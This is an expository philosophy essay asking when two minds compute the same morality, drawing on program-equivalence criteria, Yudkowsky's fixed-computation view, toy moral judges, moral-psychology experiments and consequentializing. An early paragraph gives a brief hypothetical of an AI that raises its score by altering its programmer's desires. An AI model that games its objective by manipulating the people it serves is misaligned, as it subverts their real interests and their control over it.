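# When Do Two Minds Compute the Same Morality? Extensional and Intensional Criteria of Sameness

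## What does it mean to say that two minds compute the same morality?

Some philosophers and AI researchers describe a person's morality as a computation that takes in a case (a description of a situation and an act) and produces a verdict, such as "permitted" or "forbidden". On this view, two people share a morality when their minds carry out the same computation, but it is unclear what counts as the same. Two pocket calculators can show the same answers while their circuits differ, and two people can agree on every case they have been given and disagree on the next. The claim that two minds compute the same morality therefore needs a criterion of sameness. Computer scientists face the same question about programs, and their proposed criteria conflict.

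### Functions, programs and algorithms

Mathematicians usually understand a function as a pairing of inputs with outputs. On this conception, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lambda Calculus* (2012) sets out, two functions are identical exactly when they assign the same outputs to the same inputs, regardless of how one gets from input to output. A program is a text in a programming language that tells a machine how to get from input to output, and many different programs can compute the same function. An algorithm is the method that a program expresses. It is harder to define, but most people would say that two programs in different languages can express the same algorithm.

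Two programs can compute the same function by different methods. *When are two algorithms the same?* (Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich, 2008) compares two versions of Euclid's method for finding the largest number that divides two given numbers. One version divides the larger number by the smaller, then repeats with the smaller number and the remainder until the remainder is zero. The other, which is closer to what Euclid wrote, keeps subtracting the smaller number from the larger until the two are equal. Given 21 and 6, the first version finds a remainder of 3, finds that 3 divides 6 exactly, and returns 3. The second reduces 21 to 15, 9 and then 3, subtracts 3 from 6, and also returns 3. Blass and colleagues consider it debatable whether the two programs are the same algorithm, and they argue that no precise definition will ever capture what people mean by "the same algorithm".

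The two simplest tests for whether two programs are the same both give odd results, as Doubrovinski (2025) points out in *A metric on programs computing the same function*. If programs are the same whenever they compute the same function, then a fast method for finding the shortest set of links that connects every point in a network is the same as a brute-force search that takes astronomically longer. If their texts must match exactly, then adding a comment, which the machine ignores, produces a different program. Researchers have explored criteria between these two. Yanofsky, in *Towards a Definition of an Algorithm*, treats quicksort and mergesort, two standard methods for sorting a list, as different algorithms for one function, but thinks that whether two programs are essentially the same "is really a subjective decision". If that is true of sorting programs, there is little reason to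 expect the question to be easier for moral judgment.

### Morality as a fixed computation

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early researcher on AI safety, developed a detailed version of the computational view in a series of blog posts in the summer of 2008. He was addressing a practical problem, which *Morality as Fixed Computation* (2008) illustrates with an AI built to "do what I want". The AI scores 20 points for providing twenty units of something the programmer weakly desires, and 60 points for thirty units of something the programmer strongly desires. If what the programmer wants now is scarce, the AI can score higher by altering the programmer to crave something plentiful, such as iron atoms, and then supplying them. Hardly anyone would call that a good outcome, which Yudkowsky takes as evidence that people do not judge a future by whether its inhabitants get what they want.

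Yudkowsky explains the difference with two calculators. When someone presses 2, + and 3, a Type 1 calculator computes the answer to "What is 2 + 3?", and only 5 is correct. A Type 2 calculator computes the answer to "What does this calculator output when you press 2, + and 3?", so whatever number it displays is correct. The AI that does what its programmer wants resembles the Type 2 calculator. Moral thought, on Yudkowsky's account, resembles Type 1. A person wondering what to do is not asking "What will I decide to do?", because any decision would answer that correctly.

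The post was a reply to the philosopher Toby Ord, who had summarized Yudkowsky's position as the view that "I should X" means that I would attempt X if I were fully informed. Yudkowsky rejected this summary. On his view, "I should X" means that X answers a particular question, which begins "What will save my people? How can we all have more fun?" and goes on to include many other concerns. The speaker may be unable to state the whole question, but "should" still refers to it, and the question stays the same if the speaker's desires change.

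On the fixed-computation view, "right" names one particular computation, whatever anyone comes to want. Yudkowsky's *The Meaning of Right* (2008) treats "right" as a function of the situation alone, rather than a function of a person and a situation that looks up the person's current standards and applies them. If someone slipped Yudkowsky a pill that made him want to kill people, killing would still be wrong, and the pill would only have caused something other than morality to control his behavior. If "right" also took the person as an input, killing would become right for him once the pill took effect.

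Saul Kripke coined the term "rigid designator" for a name that keeps its object in this way. It designates the same thing in every possible world where that thing exists, and never designates anything else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rigid Designators* explains the idea with Kripke's example of Hesperus, an old name for Venus as seen in the evening. "Hesperus" picks out Venus even when we discuss how things might have gone. "The brightest non-lunar object in the evening sky" does not, because it might have picked out Mars if cosmic dust had obscured Venus. On the fixed-computation view, "right" works like the name and "what I want" works like the description. People in the world of the pill might say "killing is right", but rigidity concerns a word as its actual speakers use it, and those people would be using the same sound for another computation. Yudkowsky has resisted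 the label, saying that he cares about the thing and not the word for it, but several philosophers have read him this way, and the reading fits the pill example well.

Even when two names are rigid, however, it can take a discovery to establish that they refer to the same thing. Early observers called Venus Hesperus in the evening and Phosphorus in the morning, and only later did people discover that the two are one body. They could discover this because there is a fact about whether the planet in the evening sky is the planet in the morning sky. Yudkowsky needs a similar fact about computations. In *The Meaning of Right*, he writes that when he speaks of his "big function" and a reader speaks of "right", they are following "two different pointers to the same unverbalizable abstract computation". We can track a planet across the sky, but it is much less clear what we would track to establish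 that two pointers lead to the same computation.

Comparing two people's opinions is not enough to tell whether they compute the same morality, because the computation is not a list of opinions. Yudkowsky's *Moral Error and Moral Disagreement* (2008) describes a person's morality as "a compact folded specification, and not a flat list of outputs". His earlier *Artificial Addition* draws a similar contrast. It imagines people who can add but have no idea how they do it, and whose calculators work from a giant table of sums that experts typed in by hand. The table covers only the sums someone thought to enter, while a short rule for addition covers all of them. Short rules can also have consequences that nobody could guess by looking at them. Yudkowsky mentions a Turing machine (a very simple abstract computer) with only six states and two symbols that writes more than 10<sup>1439</sup> ones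 before it halts. A person could know the machine's whole design and have no idea what it will write. Yudkowsky holds that people can likewise have a morality and be wrong about its verdicts.

In *The Meaning of Right*, the specification includes the speaker's present values and also the arguments that would sway the speaker if the speaker heard them. A person's current values then approximate the ones that person would hold after hearing everything, "to whatever extent such an extrapolation is coherent".

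### Bob and Sally

The philosopher Richard Chappell raised an objection to Yudkowsky's analysis of morality that shows why it matters whether two minds compute the same morality. Bob says that abortion is wrong and Sally says that it is not, so they appear to disagree. But if Bob uses "wrong" to mean "prohibited by Bob's morality", and his morality does prohibit abortion, then he has said something true, and Sally has no reason to deny it. If Sally means "prohibited by Sally's morality", and her morality allows abortion, she has said something true as well. They contradict each other no more than two people do when one says "I am hungry" and the other says "I am not". Since people do disagree about abortion, Chappell concluded that Yudkowsky was not analyzing morality.

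Yudkowsky's answer, in *Moral Error and Moral Disagreement*, starts from the point about folded specifications. Bob has no direct access to the output of his own morality. He might say that it prohibits abortion because he wrongly believes that fetuses are aware of the outside world, so nobody can assume that it does merely because he says so. Yudkowsky then argues that two people can disagree only if they are talking about the same thing and could be wrong about it. If Bob and Sally refer to one computation, both conditions hold and at least one of them is mistaken about its output. If they refer to two different computations, their mistake is believing that they disagree. A paperclip maximizer and a pencil maximizer, for example, will do different things but have nothing to disagree about.

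Yudkowsky expects that humans are seldom in the position of those machines, because they share a psychology, and he recommends against telling another human that there is nothing to argue about. He would even say that a psychopath shares a moral frame of reference with other people if the psychopath, fully informed, would choose to take a cure. In a comment on the post, Chappell replied that Sally and Bob could disagree even if one or both were impervious to rational argument, and that the theory's denial of this counts significantly against it.

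Chappell's reply is a serious one, but it is hard to say how high the cost is before knowing when two people count as referring to one computation. If their brains had to match neuron by neuron, no two people would ever share a morality, and no moral disagreement would ever have taken place. If their stated opinions had to match, Bob and Sally would fail the test over abortion itself, and every dispute would prove that the parties had no common subject. Yudkowsky needs something that most humans pass and the paperclip machine fails. It also has to compare the verdicts that two computations would really deliver, which may not be the ones Bob and Sally announce. (Which facts about Bob make it the case that he is running one computation and not another is a further question, and Chappell pressed that one too.)

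### Four candidate criteria

Yudkowsky's writings from that summer suggest several criteria, and he does not choose among them. He imagines a hundred calculators that multiply 19 by 103 in a hundred different ways. All of them should show 1957, because they compute the same function. Elsewhere in the same discussion he considers two calculators with identical circuit diagrams, which, unlike the hundred, also share a mechanism. Someone who knows that the diagrams are identical can predict that the answers will match without knowing what the diagrams contain. Perhaps Yudkowsky meant the diagrams only as evidence that the two devices compute the same function, which would reconcile the passages. But his inclusion of the arguments that would sway a person seems to require a further match, in how two people would change. And in his imagined dialogue between Bob and Sally, Bob is content if the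 meaning of "wrong" is "similar up to the third decimal place", or similar enough to give similar answers on the issue at hand.

These remarks can be sorted into four criteria. P(c) is the verdict mind P gives on case c, and Q(c) is mind Q's verdict on the same case.

- *Actual-case agreement* holds when P(c) = Q(c) for every case that has in fact arisen or that someone has tested. Bob's remark about the issue at hand comes closest to this.
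- *Extensional sameness* holds when P(c) = Q(c) for every possible case, so that the two minds compute one function. The hundred calculators meet this standard for multiplication.
- *Process equivalence*, which computer scientists call bisimilarity, holds when two minds can match each other's every move, step after step. It compares moral outlooks. A moral outlook is the state a mind is in at a time, and it fixes both the mind's current verdicts and how it would change. Two outlooks are equivalent if they give the same verdicts now, and if any argument that moves one of them to a new outlook moves the other to an equivalent one.
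- *Intensional sameness* holds when two minds reach their verdicts by the same procedure, as calculators with identical circuits do. Applying this criterion requires a choice of grain, meaning how much detail of a procedure counts. Euclid's two versions differ if each subtraction counts as a step, and arguably coincide if one looks only at the remainders.

The four criteria run from least to most demanding, at least if the grain in the last one is fine. Two minds that match on all possible cases also match on the actual ones, and two that would also change in step match on all possible cases today. The phrase about decimal places introduces a tolerance, which could apply to any of the four.

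Computer scientists place bisimilarity differently among the criteria of sameness. Doubrovinski puts it between computing the same function and having the same text, while Yanofsky mentions it alongside "perform the same operation" at the loose end of the scale. Its position depends largely on what counts as a move. A program that takes one input, returns one output and stops has little to match beyond its outputs, whereas there is more to match in a person who hears an argument on Monday and judges differently on Tuesday.

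### Two meanings of "intensional"

Computer scientists and philosophers use the word "intensional" for different things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on the lambda calculus, a notation for functions, traces the confusion to two traditions. In one, logicians who study the foundations of mathematics call a function extensional when they identify it with its pairs of inputs and outputs, and intensional when they identify it with a rule for getting from input to output. Computer scientists follow this usage.

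Philosophers of language use possible worlds to distinguish extensional from intensional equivalence. "The highest mountain on earth" and "the highest mountain in the Himalayas" both refer to Everest, so they are extensionally equivalent in the actual world. To be intensionally equivalent, they would have to agree in every possible world, and they would refer to different mountains in a world where Mount Rushmore stood 30,000 feet taller. The rules "add one" and "add two, then subtract one" agree in every possible world, since arithmetic does not vary. Philosophers therefore count them as intensionally equivalent, although they are different rules, and call the difference between them "hyperintensional".

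Computer scientists and philosophers use "extensional" and "intensional" differently when they apply the terms to morality. A computer scientist treats a case that has never arisen as another input, while a philosopher places it in another possible world. Agreement about such cases is therefore part of extensional sameness in the computer scientist's sense, but intensional sameness in the philosopher's.

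| What two minds have in common | Computer scientist's term | Philosopher's term |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts on actual cases | agreement on the tested inputs | extensional |
| Verdicts on all possible cases | extensional | intensional |
| The procedure behind the verdicts | intensional | hyperintensional |

The definitions of the four criteria follow the computer scientist's column. For readers from philosophy, this means that "extensional sameness" here includes agreement on counterfactual cases.

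### Three toy judges

Real moralities are too complicated to test a criterion on, so we will use three very small ones. Each is a program that takes a case and returns a verdict. A case describes an act with three numbers: *k* is the number of people the act kills, *s* is the number it saves, and *u* is 1 if it uses a victim as a means to saving the others and 0 if it does not.

The Rule judge permits the act if *s* is greater than *k* and *u* is 0. The Price judge permits it if *s* − *k* − 1000*u* is above zero, which means subtracting a thousand lives for using a victim. The Infinite-price judge uses the same formula with infinity in place of 1000. Infinity times zero has no definite value in ordinary arithmetic, so this judge's definition must also specify that the subtracted term is zero when *u* is 0.

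Suppose a surgeon kills one patient to transplant the organs into five others who would otherwise die. Here *k* = 1, *s* = 5 and *u* = 1.

| Judge | Working | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | 5 is greater than 1, but *u* is not 0 | forbidden |
| Price | 5 − 1 − 1000 = −996 | forbidden |
| Infinite-price | 5 − 1 − ∞ = −∞ | forbidden |

The three judges reach the same verdict by different computations. The Rule judge forbids using a victim outright, without weighing it against the lives saved. The Price judge treats using a victim as a penalty on the same scale as deaths, and in this case the penalty exceeds the benefit by 996 lives. The Infinite-price judge also subtracts a penalty, but one that no number of lives saved could outweigh. An observer who saw only the word "forbidden" three times could not tell which program had produced which verdict.

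## Is agreement on the cases that actually arise enough?

Actual-case agreement is the least demanding of the four criteria and the one that people can check. We learn about other people's moralities from what they say and do, not by inspecting their moral procedures, and we can only infer from that record how they would judge further cases. If two people have agreed about everything so far, it may seem pointless to add that their moralities might still differ.

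Cooperation may also require only agreement on the cases that actually arise. Two doctors, one who thinks about duties and one who thinks about outcomes, can work together well on a hospital's ethics committee for thirty years if they reach the same decision about each patient.

The philosopher Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), gives an example that supports this attitude, although he goes on to argue against it. Humans meet Martians who behave just as humans do, and the two peoples trade and enjoy each other's movies. Their psychologists then discover that Martian minds work by very different mechanisms. Block thinks it would be "crude human chauvinism" to conclude that the Martians are not intelligent. If the Martians had condemned the same murders and kept the same kinds of promises as humans, it would seem just as chauvinistic to deny that they share our morality. But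 Block's Martians would also behave as humans do in situations that have never arisen, and a record of past verdicts doesn't cover those situations.

### Two judges with one history

The Rule judge and the Price judge can differ only over acts that use a victim, which the Rule judge always forbids and the Price judge permits when *s* − *k* exceeds 1,000. They therefore agree on every case in which *s* − *k* is at most 1,000, and a record containing only such cases can't show which judge produced it. In each of the following three cases, someone kills one victim as a means of saving others.

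| People saved | *s* − *k* | Rule judge | Price judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | forbidden | forbidden |
| 1,001 | 1,000 | forbidden | forbidden |
| 1,002 | 1,001 | forbidden | permitted |

In a world without catastrophes, these judges could sit side by side for centuries and never disagree.

A longer record does not solve the problem. Suppose that the largest value of *s* − *k* in the record so far is *m*. Any judge that charges a price of *m* or more for using a victim will agree with the Rule judge on the whole record, and there are infinitely many such prices. If a larger case comes up and the Rule judge forbids the act again, that eliminates the lower prices and leaves infinitely many others. (Saul Kripke raised a more radical version of this problem, about whether anything in a person's past settles which rule that person was following.)

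Actual-case agreement also makes sameness depend on events outside the two minds. By this criterion, the Rule judge and the Price judge have the same morality until someone can save 1,002 people by killing one, and different moralities from then on, even though neither program has changed. A defender could coherently reply that "the same morality" only meant "the same so far", but would then have to give up the claim that the two minds were computing the same thing.

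One hypothetical question about a catastrophe can separate the two judges before a real one happens, and the answer then counts as a tested case. This works for the toy judges because they give the same verdict whether a case is real or imagined, which may not be true of people.

### A table of stored answers

A system that applies no principle could also produce the same record of verdicts. Suppose that in every past case *k* and *s* were whole numbers from 0 to 9. That allows 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 different cases, and a table with 200 rows can hold the Rule judge's verdict on each. The table matches the Price judge equally well. A system using this table only looks up the row for a case and returns the verdict listed there, without comparing lives saved with lives lost or checking a prohibition. It has no verdict for a case with ten deaths.

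Block's argument uses a table that is harder to exhaust. He imagines programmers who list every conversation that people could type in an hour in which at least one party's contributions are sensible. The list is enormous but finite, because a person can type only finitely many strings in that time. To keep the replies convincing, the programmers might write what Block's Aunt Bertha would answer. When an interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds all stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. After the interrogator's next remark, the machine looks for conversations that begin with all three sentences, and so on.

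Such a machine would respond sensibly to anything typed within the hour, yet Block writes that it "has the intelligence of a toaster". The intelligence it shows belongs to its programmers. Block compares the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other, and who would seem a genius to anyone who looked only at the moves.

If the interrogator types in moral cases, the machine returns Aunt Bertha's verdicts, even on cases she has never considered, because the programmers worked out in advance what she would think. If Block is right about intelligence, the machine seems to have no morality of its own and only reproduces hers. Sharing a morality may require less than intelligence does, but a device that cannot think about a case seems unlikely to have a moral view of it.

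*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, rejects his conclusion and argues that the machine's linguistic behavior, not the nature of its internal processes, shows that it lacks intelligence. Block denies that his argument is chauvinistic, because it excludes only one kind of internal process and leaves the Martians free to be intelligent in their own way. This dispute matters more for extensional sameness than for actual-case agreement, since Block's machine would match Aunt Bertha even on cases that nobody has put to either of them. The table with 200 rows is a sufficient objection to actual-case agreement.

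### Guilt and fairness in a trust game

Real people can also agree over a long run of cases and disagree in others. van Baar, Chang and Sanfey (2019), in *The computational and neural substrates of moral strategies in social decision-making*, showed this with the Hidden Multiplier Trust Game. In each round, an Investor has 10 tokens, which are worth money, and can send any number of them to a Trustee. The experimenter multiplies the tokens sent, and the Trustee decides how many to return, if any. The Investor believes that the multiplier is always 4, but it is 4 in half of the rounds, 2 in a quarter and 6 in a quarter. The Trustee knows both the true multiplier and what the Investor believes.

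Suppose the Investor sends all 10 tokens. The Investor thinks the Trustee has received 40, and the researchers assume the Investor expects half of them back. A guilt-averse Trustee returns 20 whatever the multiplier was, to avoid disappointing the Investor. An inequity-averse Trustee returns half of what actually arrived, so that both players end up with equal amounts. A greedy Trustee returns nothing. The researchers also predicted a type they call the moral opportunist, who follows either guilt aversion or inequity aversion, depending on which lets the Trustee keep more tokens in that round.

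| Multiplier | Tokens received | Guilt-averse return | Inequity-averse return | Opportunist return | Greedy return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 20 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 4 | 40 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| 6 | 60 | 20 | 30 | 20 | 0 |

In an ordinary trust game the multiplier stays at 4, so only the middle row comes up, and nobody could tell a guilt-averse Trustee from an inequity-averse one. Even with the hidden multipliers, an Investor who sends 10 tokens every round gets back an average of 20 from either of them (and 17.5 from an opportunist). An Investor who cares only about average returns has no reason to prefer guilt aversion to inequity aversion, at least while the mix of multipliers stays the same. This illustrates the argument from cooperation and also its limits, since if every multiplier were 2, the guilt-averse Trustee would return twice as much as the inequity-averse one.

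The match in the middle row is exact only when the Investor sends everything. If the Investor sends 6 tokens and keeps 4, a multiplier of 4 gives the Trustee 24. Guilt aversion then requires the Trustee to return 12, but returning 10 would leave both players with the same amount, 14.

The researchers recruited 66 students and analyzed data from 57 of them, having excluded the others for reasons such as head movement or disbelief in the task. Each student played 80 rounds as Trustee in a brain scanner. To classify the players, the researchers assumed that each one chose the return that maximized

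U = Θ × payoff − (1 − Θ) × min(guilt + Φ, inequity − Φ).

Here "payoff" is the share of the received tokens that the Trustee keeps. "Guilt" grows with the gap between the return and what the Investor expects, and "inequity" grows as the Trustee's share of all the tokens moves away from one half. Θ measures greed. The Trustee is more averse to guilt when Φ is negative and more averse to inequity when it is positive. When Φ is zero, only the smaller of the two penalties counts, which produces opportunism. With 10 tokens invested and a multiplier of 2, for example, returning 20 eliminates guilt and returning 10 eliminates inequity. Either return makes the smaller penalty zero, so a greedy Trustee returns 10.

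The researchers simulated 10,201 artificial players with different values of Θ and Φ and used an algorithm to sort them into four clusters by behavior. They then placed each student in the cluster of the nearest artificial player, which gave 24 inequity-averse players, 21 opportunists, 7 greedy players and 5 guilt-averse ones. A separate experiment with 102 people, without the scanner, found the four types in similar proportions. The players were also consistent. When the researchers fitted the formula to four fifths of a player's rounds, it accounted for an average of 86% of the variation in the rest.

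Behavior alone was therefore enough to sort the players. The researchers used the brain data to test whether the strategies differ even in rounds where they recommend the same return. They divided the brain into 200 regions and, using only the rounds with a multiplier of 4, found 27 regions in which players with similar strategies had similar patterns of activity. They then looked at the opportunists, who should switch between strategies as the multiplier changes. In 19 of the 21 opportunists, activity was relatively closer to the guilt-averse pattern when the multiplier was 6 and to the inequity-averse pattern when it was 2.

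This suggests that people can do the same thing for different reasons, but the guilt-averse pattern comes from only five people. Van Baar and colleagues found no significant difference between what the three non-greedy groups returned when the multiplier was 4 (*p* = 0.084). But with so few guilt-averse players, the test could easily have missed a real difference, which might explain some of the contrast in brain activity. They also acknowledge that the patterns are not directly interpretable, so we can't tell from a shared pattern what the players were computing. The behavioral result is firmer, and shows that people can follow different principles that predict the same choices in half of the rounds and different choices in the other half.

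### What people say and what they do

The trust game records conduct, whereas the toy judges' verdicts are closer to statements. What people do can differ from what they say. FeldmanHall and colleagues (2012), in *What we say and what we do*, quote Bertrand Russell's remark that we have one morality "which we preach but do not practice" and another that we practice but seldom preach. Anyone who applies actual-case agreement to people has to decide whether to compare their conduct or their statements.

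Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018), in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, studied the gap with a version of the trolley problem, in which someone can divert a runaway trolley from a track with five people on it to a track with one. Students first read ten imaginary dilemmas of this type and rated how appropriate it would be to sacrifice one to save several. One to two weeks later, 192 of them came to a laboratory, one at a time, and saw two cages connected to an electroshock machine, one with five mice in it and the other with one. The experimenter said that in 20 seconds the five mice would receive a very painful but nonlethal shock, unless the student pressed a button to redirect it to the single mouse. No mouse actually received a shock. A separate group of 83 students rated the same ten dilemmas, then read a description of the mouse experiment and said whether they would press the button.

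Of the students who only imagined the mice, 34% chose to let the five receive the shock, compared with 16% of those who faced real mice. Students' ratings of the ten dilemmas predicted whether they said they would press the button for the imaginary mice, with each extra point on the five-point scale roughly doubling the odds (odds ratio 2.14). The ratings did not significantly predict whether students pressed it for the real mice (odds ratio 1.35, *p* = 0.41). However, students who had approved of sacrifice in the ten dilemmas reported less doubt and discomfort about their real decision.

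The second group was asked whether they would press the button, not whether pressing it was right. The fall from 34% to 16% therefore compares one group's predictions with another group's actions, which is not quite a gap between moral verdicts and conduct. *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence*, a critique of the main psychological theory in this area, adds that a choice does not reveal the reasoning behind it. The students who faced real mice may have reasoned as the others did and merely had a lower threshold for acting.

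The ratings of the ten dilemmas are genuine verdicts, but the finding that they failed to predict conduct is weaker than it looks. Evans and Brandt (2019) pointed out that a significant result in one group and a nonsignificant result in another do not show that the groups differ. When they tested the difference directly, it was not significant (*p* = 0.32), although the study had less than a 50% chance of detecting a medium-sized difference. In reply, Bostyn and Roets (2019) agreed that their study could not settle the question, but still thought it more likely than not that people's answers to imaginary dilemmas predict their imaginary choices better than their real ones.

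Later experiments have found that what people say they would do is related, though not closely, to what they do. *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys* reports two studies in which 794 participants chose whether to let two people receive painful shocks or redirect the shock to a third person, and this time the shocks were real. According to its abstract, answers to hypothetical dilemmas "moderately predict" these choices. Bostyn, in *What a real-life 'trolley problem' reveals about morality*, calls the connection "only very modest". Dickinson (2026), in *Consequential Ethical Dilemmas*, replaced the people on the tracks with other participants' one-dollar bonuses. Among 301 participants, answers to hypothetical trolley problems given four to five years earlier helped to predict who would consistently choose to destroy the fewest bonuses. That is a long time for such answers to remain predictive,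 although a dollar is a small stake.

The experiment with real shocks to people also raises a problem about what counts as the same case. Each participant chose twice, the second time after watching the first shock take effect, and about a third switched, mostly to spread the pain more fairly. The numbers of people at risk were the same both times, so a description that gave only the numbers would make these participants look inconsistent. If the description includes who has already suffered, they may have applied a single principle throughout. Two observers could therefore disagree about whether two people's records match simply because the observers describe the cases differently.

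It is unclear whether to compare moralities by what people say or by what they do. If only deeds count, people who give in to temptation have a morality that permits what they did, and nobody can act against their own morality. If only words count, a hypocrite shares the morality of anyone whose opinions the hypocrite repeats. Yudkowsky's example of the pill that makes him want to kill counts against relying on deeds. But people who have never faced a situation can be wrong about what they think of it, and the mouse experiment gives some reason to suspect that they often are.

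How much a record of agreement shows depends on which cases it includes. Forty rounds with a multiplier of 4 do little to distinguish guilt aversion from inequity aversion, but one round with a multiplier of 2 can distinguish them. Similarly, a thousand verdicts on small cases fit the Rule judge and the Price judge equally well, while one verdict on a catastrophe separates them. Agreement on cases where the most likely alternatives would give different verdicts is good evidence that two people will agree on similar cases in the future, which is enough for most joint projects. But it is only evidence of how they would judge cases that have not come up, so it cannot be what makes their moralities the same.

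## Is agreement on every possible case enough?

Extensional sameness covers cases that never come up, so the Rule judge and the Price judge have different moralities even in a world where nobody can ever save 1,002 people by killing one. Under this criterion, sameness also depends only on the two minds, so a catastrophe can only reveal a difference that already existed between them.

In mathematical terms, f and g are the same function if f(x) = g(x) for every x in their shared domain, the set of inputs that they accept. The Rule judge and the Infinite-price judge pass this test, as long as the numbers of people killed and saved are finite:

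- If *u* = 0, the Infinite-price judge subtracts no penalty and permits the act when *s* − *k* is above zero. This happens exactly when *s* is greater than *k*, which is the Rule judge's test.
- If *u* = 1, the Infinite-price judge arrives at −∞ whatever *s* and *k* are, and forbids the act. The Rule judge forbids it too.

There are no other cases, so the two judges never disagree. By this criterion they have the same morality, although one applies a prohibition and the other does a subtraction.

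### What counts as a case

The definition presupposes a domain, and for moralities someone has to choose it. Both minds must receive cases described in the same terms, so the descriptions must include every distinction that either mind draws. A judge who cares whether the victim consented can't work with *k*, *s* and *u* alone. To compare that judge with the other three, we have to add consent to every case description, even though the other three will ignore it.

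As in the experiment with real shocks, a description that leaves something out can make a consistent person look inconsistent. *What Matters and How it Matters* (Dietrich and List, 2017) discusses an example from the economist Amartya Sen, in which a polite dinner guest never takes the biggest piece of cake. Offered a big, a medium and a small piece, the guest may take the medium one. Offered only the medium and the small, the guest may not, because the medium piece is now the biggest. If the case is described as "taking the medium piece", the guest gives two verdicts on one case and so isn't computing a function. The verdicts are consistent if the description includes the other pieces on the plate. But a description can also include too much. If it specifies who is judging, no two people receive the same case, so their verdicts can't be compared.

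It is also unclear how strange a case may be. Suppose an act uses one victim and saves infinitely many people. The Rule judge forbids it, but the Infinite-price judge reaches no verdict, because ∞ − 1 − ∞ has no definite value. Whether these two judges have the same morality therefore depends on whether infinite rescues count as possible. If cases can involve only the eight billion or so people now alive, a judge who treats using a victim as equal to losing ten billion lives also has the same morality as the Rule judge. Some philosophers set very wide limits. In *Consequentialize This*, Brown (2011) includes choices that nobody could ever face, such as choosing never to have existed, on the ground that asking whether this would be wrong "seems not entirely incomprehensible".

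Finally, a mind may not give a usable verdict. In a moral dilemma, it forbids every available option. We can still compare it with another mind, because it has a verdict on each act, and the two match if they forbid the same acts. The comparison is harder when a mind has no verdict at all. In computer science, two programs that sometimes fail to answer compute the same function only if they fail on the same inputs and agree on all the others. By that standard, someone who has no view about eating animals has a different morality from someone who thinks it permissible, even if they eat the same food. We could instead compare two minds only where both have a verdict, but then a mind with no moral views would have the same morality as everyone.

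### No general method for checking

Even once the domain is settled, no general method can determine whether two programs compute the same function. This follows from a theorem that the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. The theorem covers properties that depend only on the function a program computes, rather than on details of its text, such as its length. If some programs have such a property and others don't, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property. Two such properties are "computes the same function as the Rule judge" and "never permits using a victim".

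No algorithm can tell, for every judge, whether it agrees with the Rule judge on every case. Given any program P, we can write a new judge that runs P, ignores the result, and then applies the Rule judge's test. The new judge gives the Rule judge's verdict on every case if P stops, and never reaches a verdict if P runs forever. An algorithm that could always tell whether a judge matches the Rule judge could therefore tell whether any program will stop, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that.

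The problem remains even if we consider only judges that always answer. Another judge could run P for as many steps as the number of people the act saves. It would then give the Rule judge's verdict if P is still running and the opposite verdict if P has stopped. This judge always answers, but it matches the Rule judge on every case only if P never stops. Trying larger and larger rescues will eventually expose any difference between the two judges, but no number of trials will establish that they agree on every case.

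Rice's theorem rules out a method that works for all programs, but particular pairs may still be easy to compare, as the Rule judge and the Infinite-price judge were. The theorem also applies only when inputs can be any size. If there are finitely many cases and both judges always answer, we could in principle check the cases one by one, but in practice there would be far too many. A hundred yes-or-no features can describe 2<sup>100</sup> cases, or about 1.27 × 10<sup>30</sup>. Checking a billion of them every second would take about 40 trillion years, nearly 3,000 times the age of the universe.

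None of this refutes the criterion, since two minds may agree on every possible case even if no one can establish that they do. But anyone who claims extensional sameness for two real minds is nearly always extrapolating from a small sample of cases or from some knowledge of how the minds work.

### Consequentializing

In moral philosophy, the question is whether two theories that agree on every possible case are really one theory. It grew out of attempts to defend act-consequentialism, the view that an act is right if no available alternative has a better outcome. Utilitarianism, the best-known version, ranks outcomes by happiness and permits killing an innocent person whenever this would produce more happiness overall, which few people accept. Philosophers consequentialize a theory that forbids such killings by keeping the consequentialist rule about acts and outcomes but ranking outcomes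 differently, so that the rule gives the same verdicts as the theory.

The recipe, as Portmore (2007) gives it in *Consequentializing moral theories*, is to take whatever the original theory treats as relevant to the rightness of acts and make it relevant to the ranking of outcomes. If breaking promises is wrong, then an outcome that includes a broken promise ranks lower. This requires a broad notion of an outcome, which covers everything that would be the case if someone performed the act, including the fact that they performed it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* describes a mechanical version, in which the outcome of every permissible act simply goes above the outcomes of its impermissible alternatives. (A theory that forbids me to break a promise even to stop two other people from breaking theirs also needs a ranking that varies from person to person.)

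Jamie Dreier, who proposed the recipe in 1993, later claimed that it works for every plausible moral view. His Extensional Equivalence Thesis, which Schroeder quotes in *Consequentializing and Its Consequences*, is that each such view "has a consequentialist extensional equivalent", meaning a consequentialist view that agrees with it about whether each act is right. In *Going Algorithmic*, Baumann (2025) compares this with Portmore's Deontic Equivalence Thesis, which is that any "remotely plausible" nonconsequentialist theory has a consequentialist counterpart with the same deontic verdicts, such as "permitted" and "forbidden". The two theses are much the same, and both assert extensional sameness in the computer scientist's sense, since the agreement has to hold in every possible world.

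The Infinite-price judge is what the recipe produces from the Rule judge. The Rule judge bans using a victim, and Schroeder explains that the consequentialist equivalent of an absolute ban is an infinite disvalue. The Infinite-price judge accordingly values each outcome in lives, counts the use of a victim as an infinite loss, and permits an act if its outcome is better than that of doing nothing, which is worth zero. (A strict consequentialist would also permit an act worth exactly zero. Charging half a life for intervening at all removes these ties and leaves the verdicts unchanged, since people come in whole numbers.)

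These two judges agree only when outcomes are certain. Some philosophers consequentialize for practical reasons. Seth Lazar, for example, wanted to apply decision theory to a nonconsequentialist morality. Standard decision theory multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability. A one-in-a-billion chance of an infinite loss therefore counts as an infinite loss, so the Infinite-price judge, extended in this way, would forbid any act that carried the slightest risk of using a victim. The Rule judge's definition doesn't mention risk, and it would be more natural to extend it to forbid only acts that are likely to use a victim. If risky acts count as cases, two judges that looked identical may have been incompletely specified.

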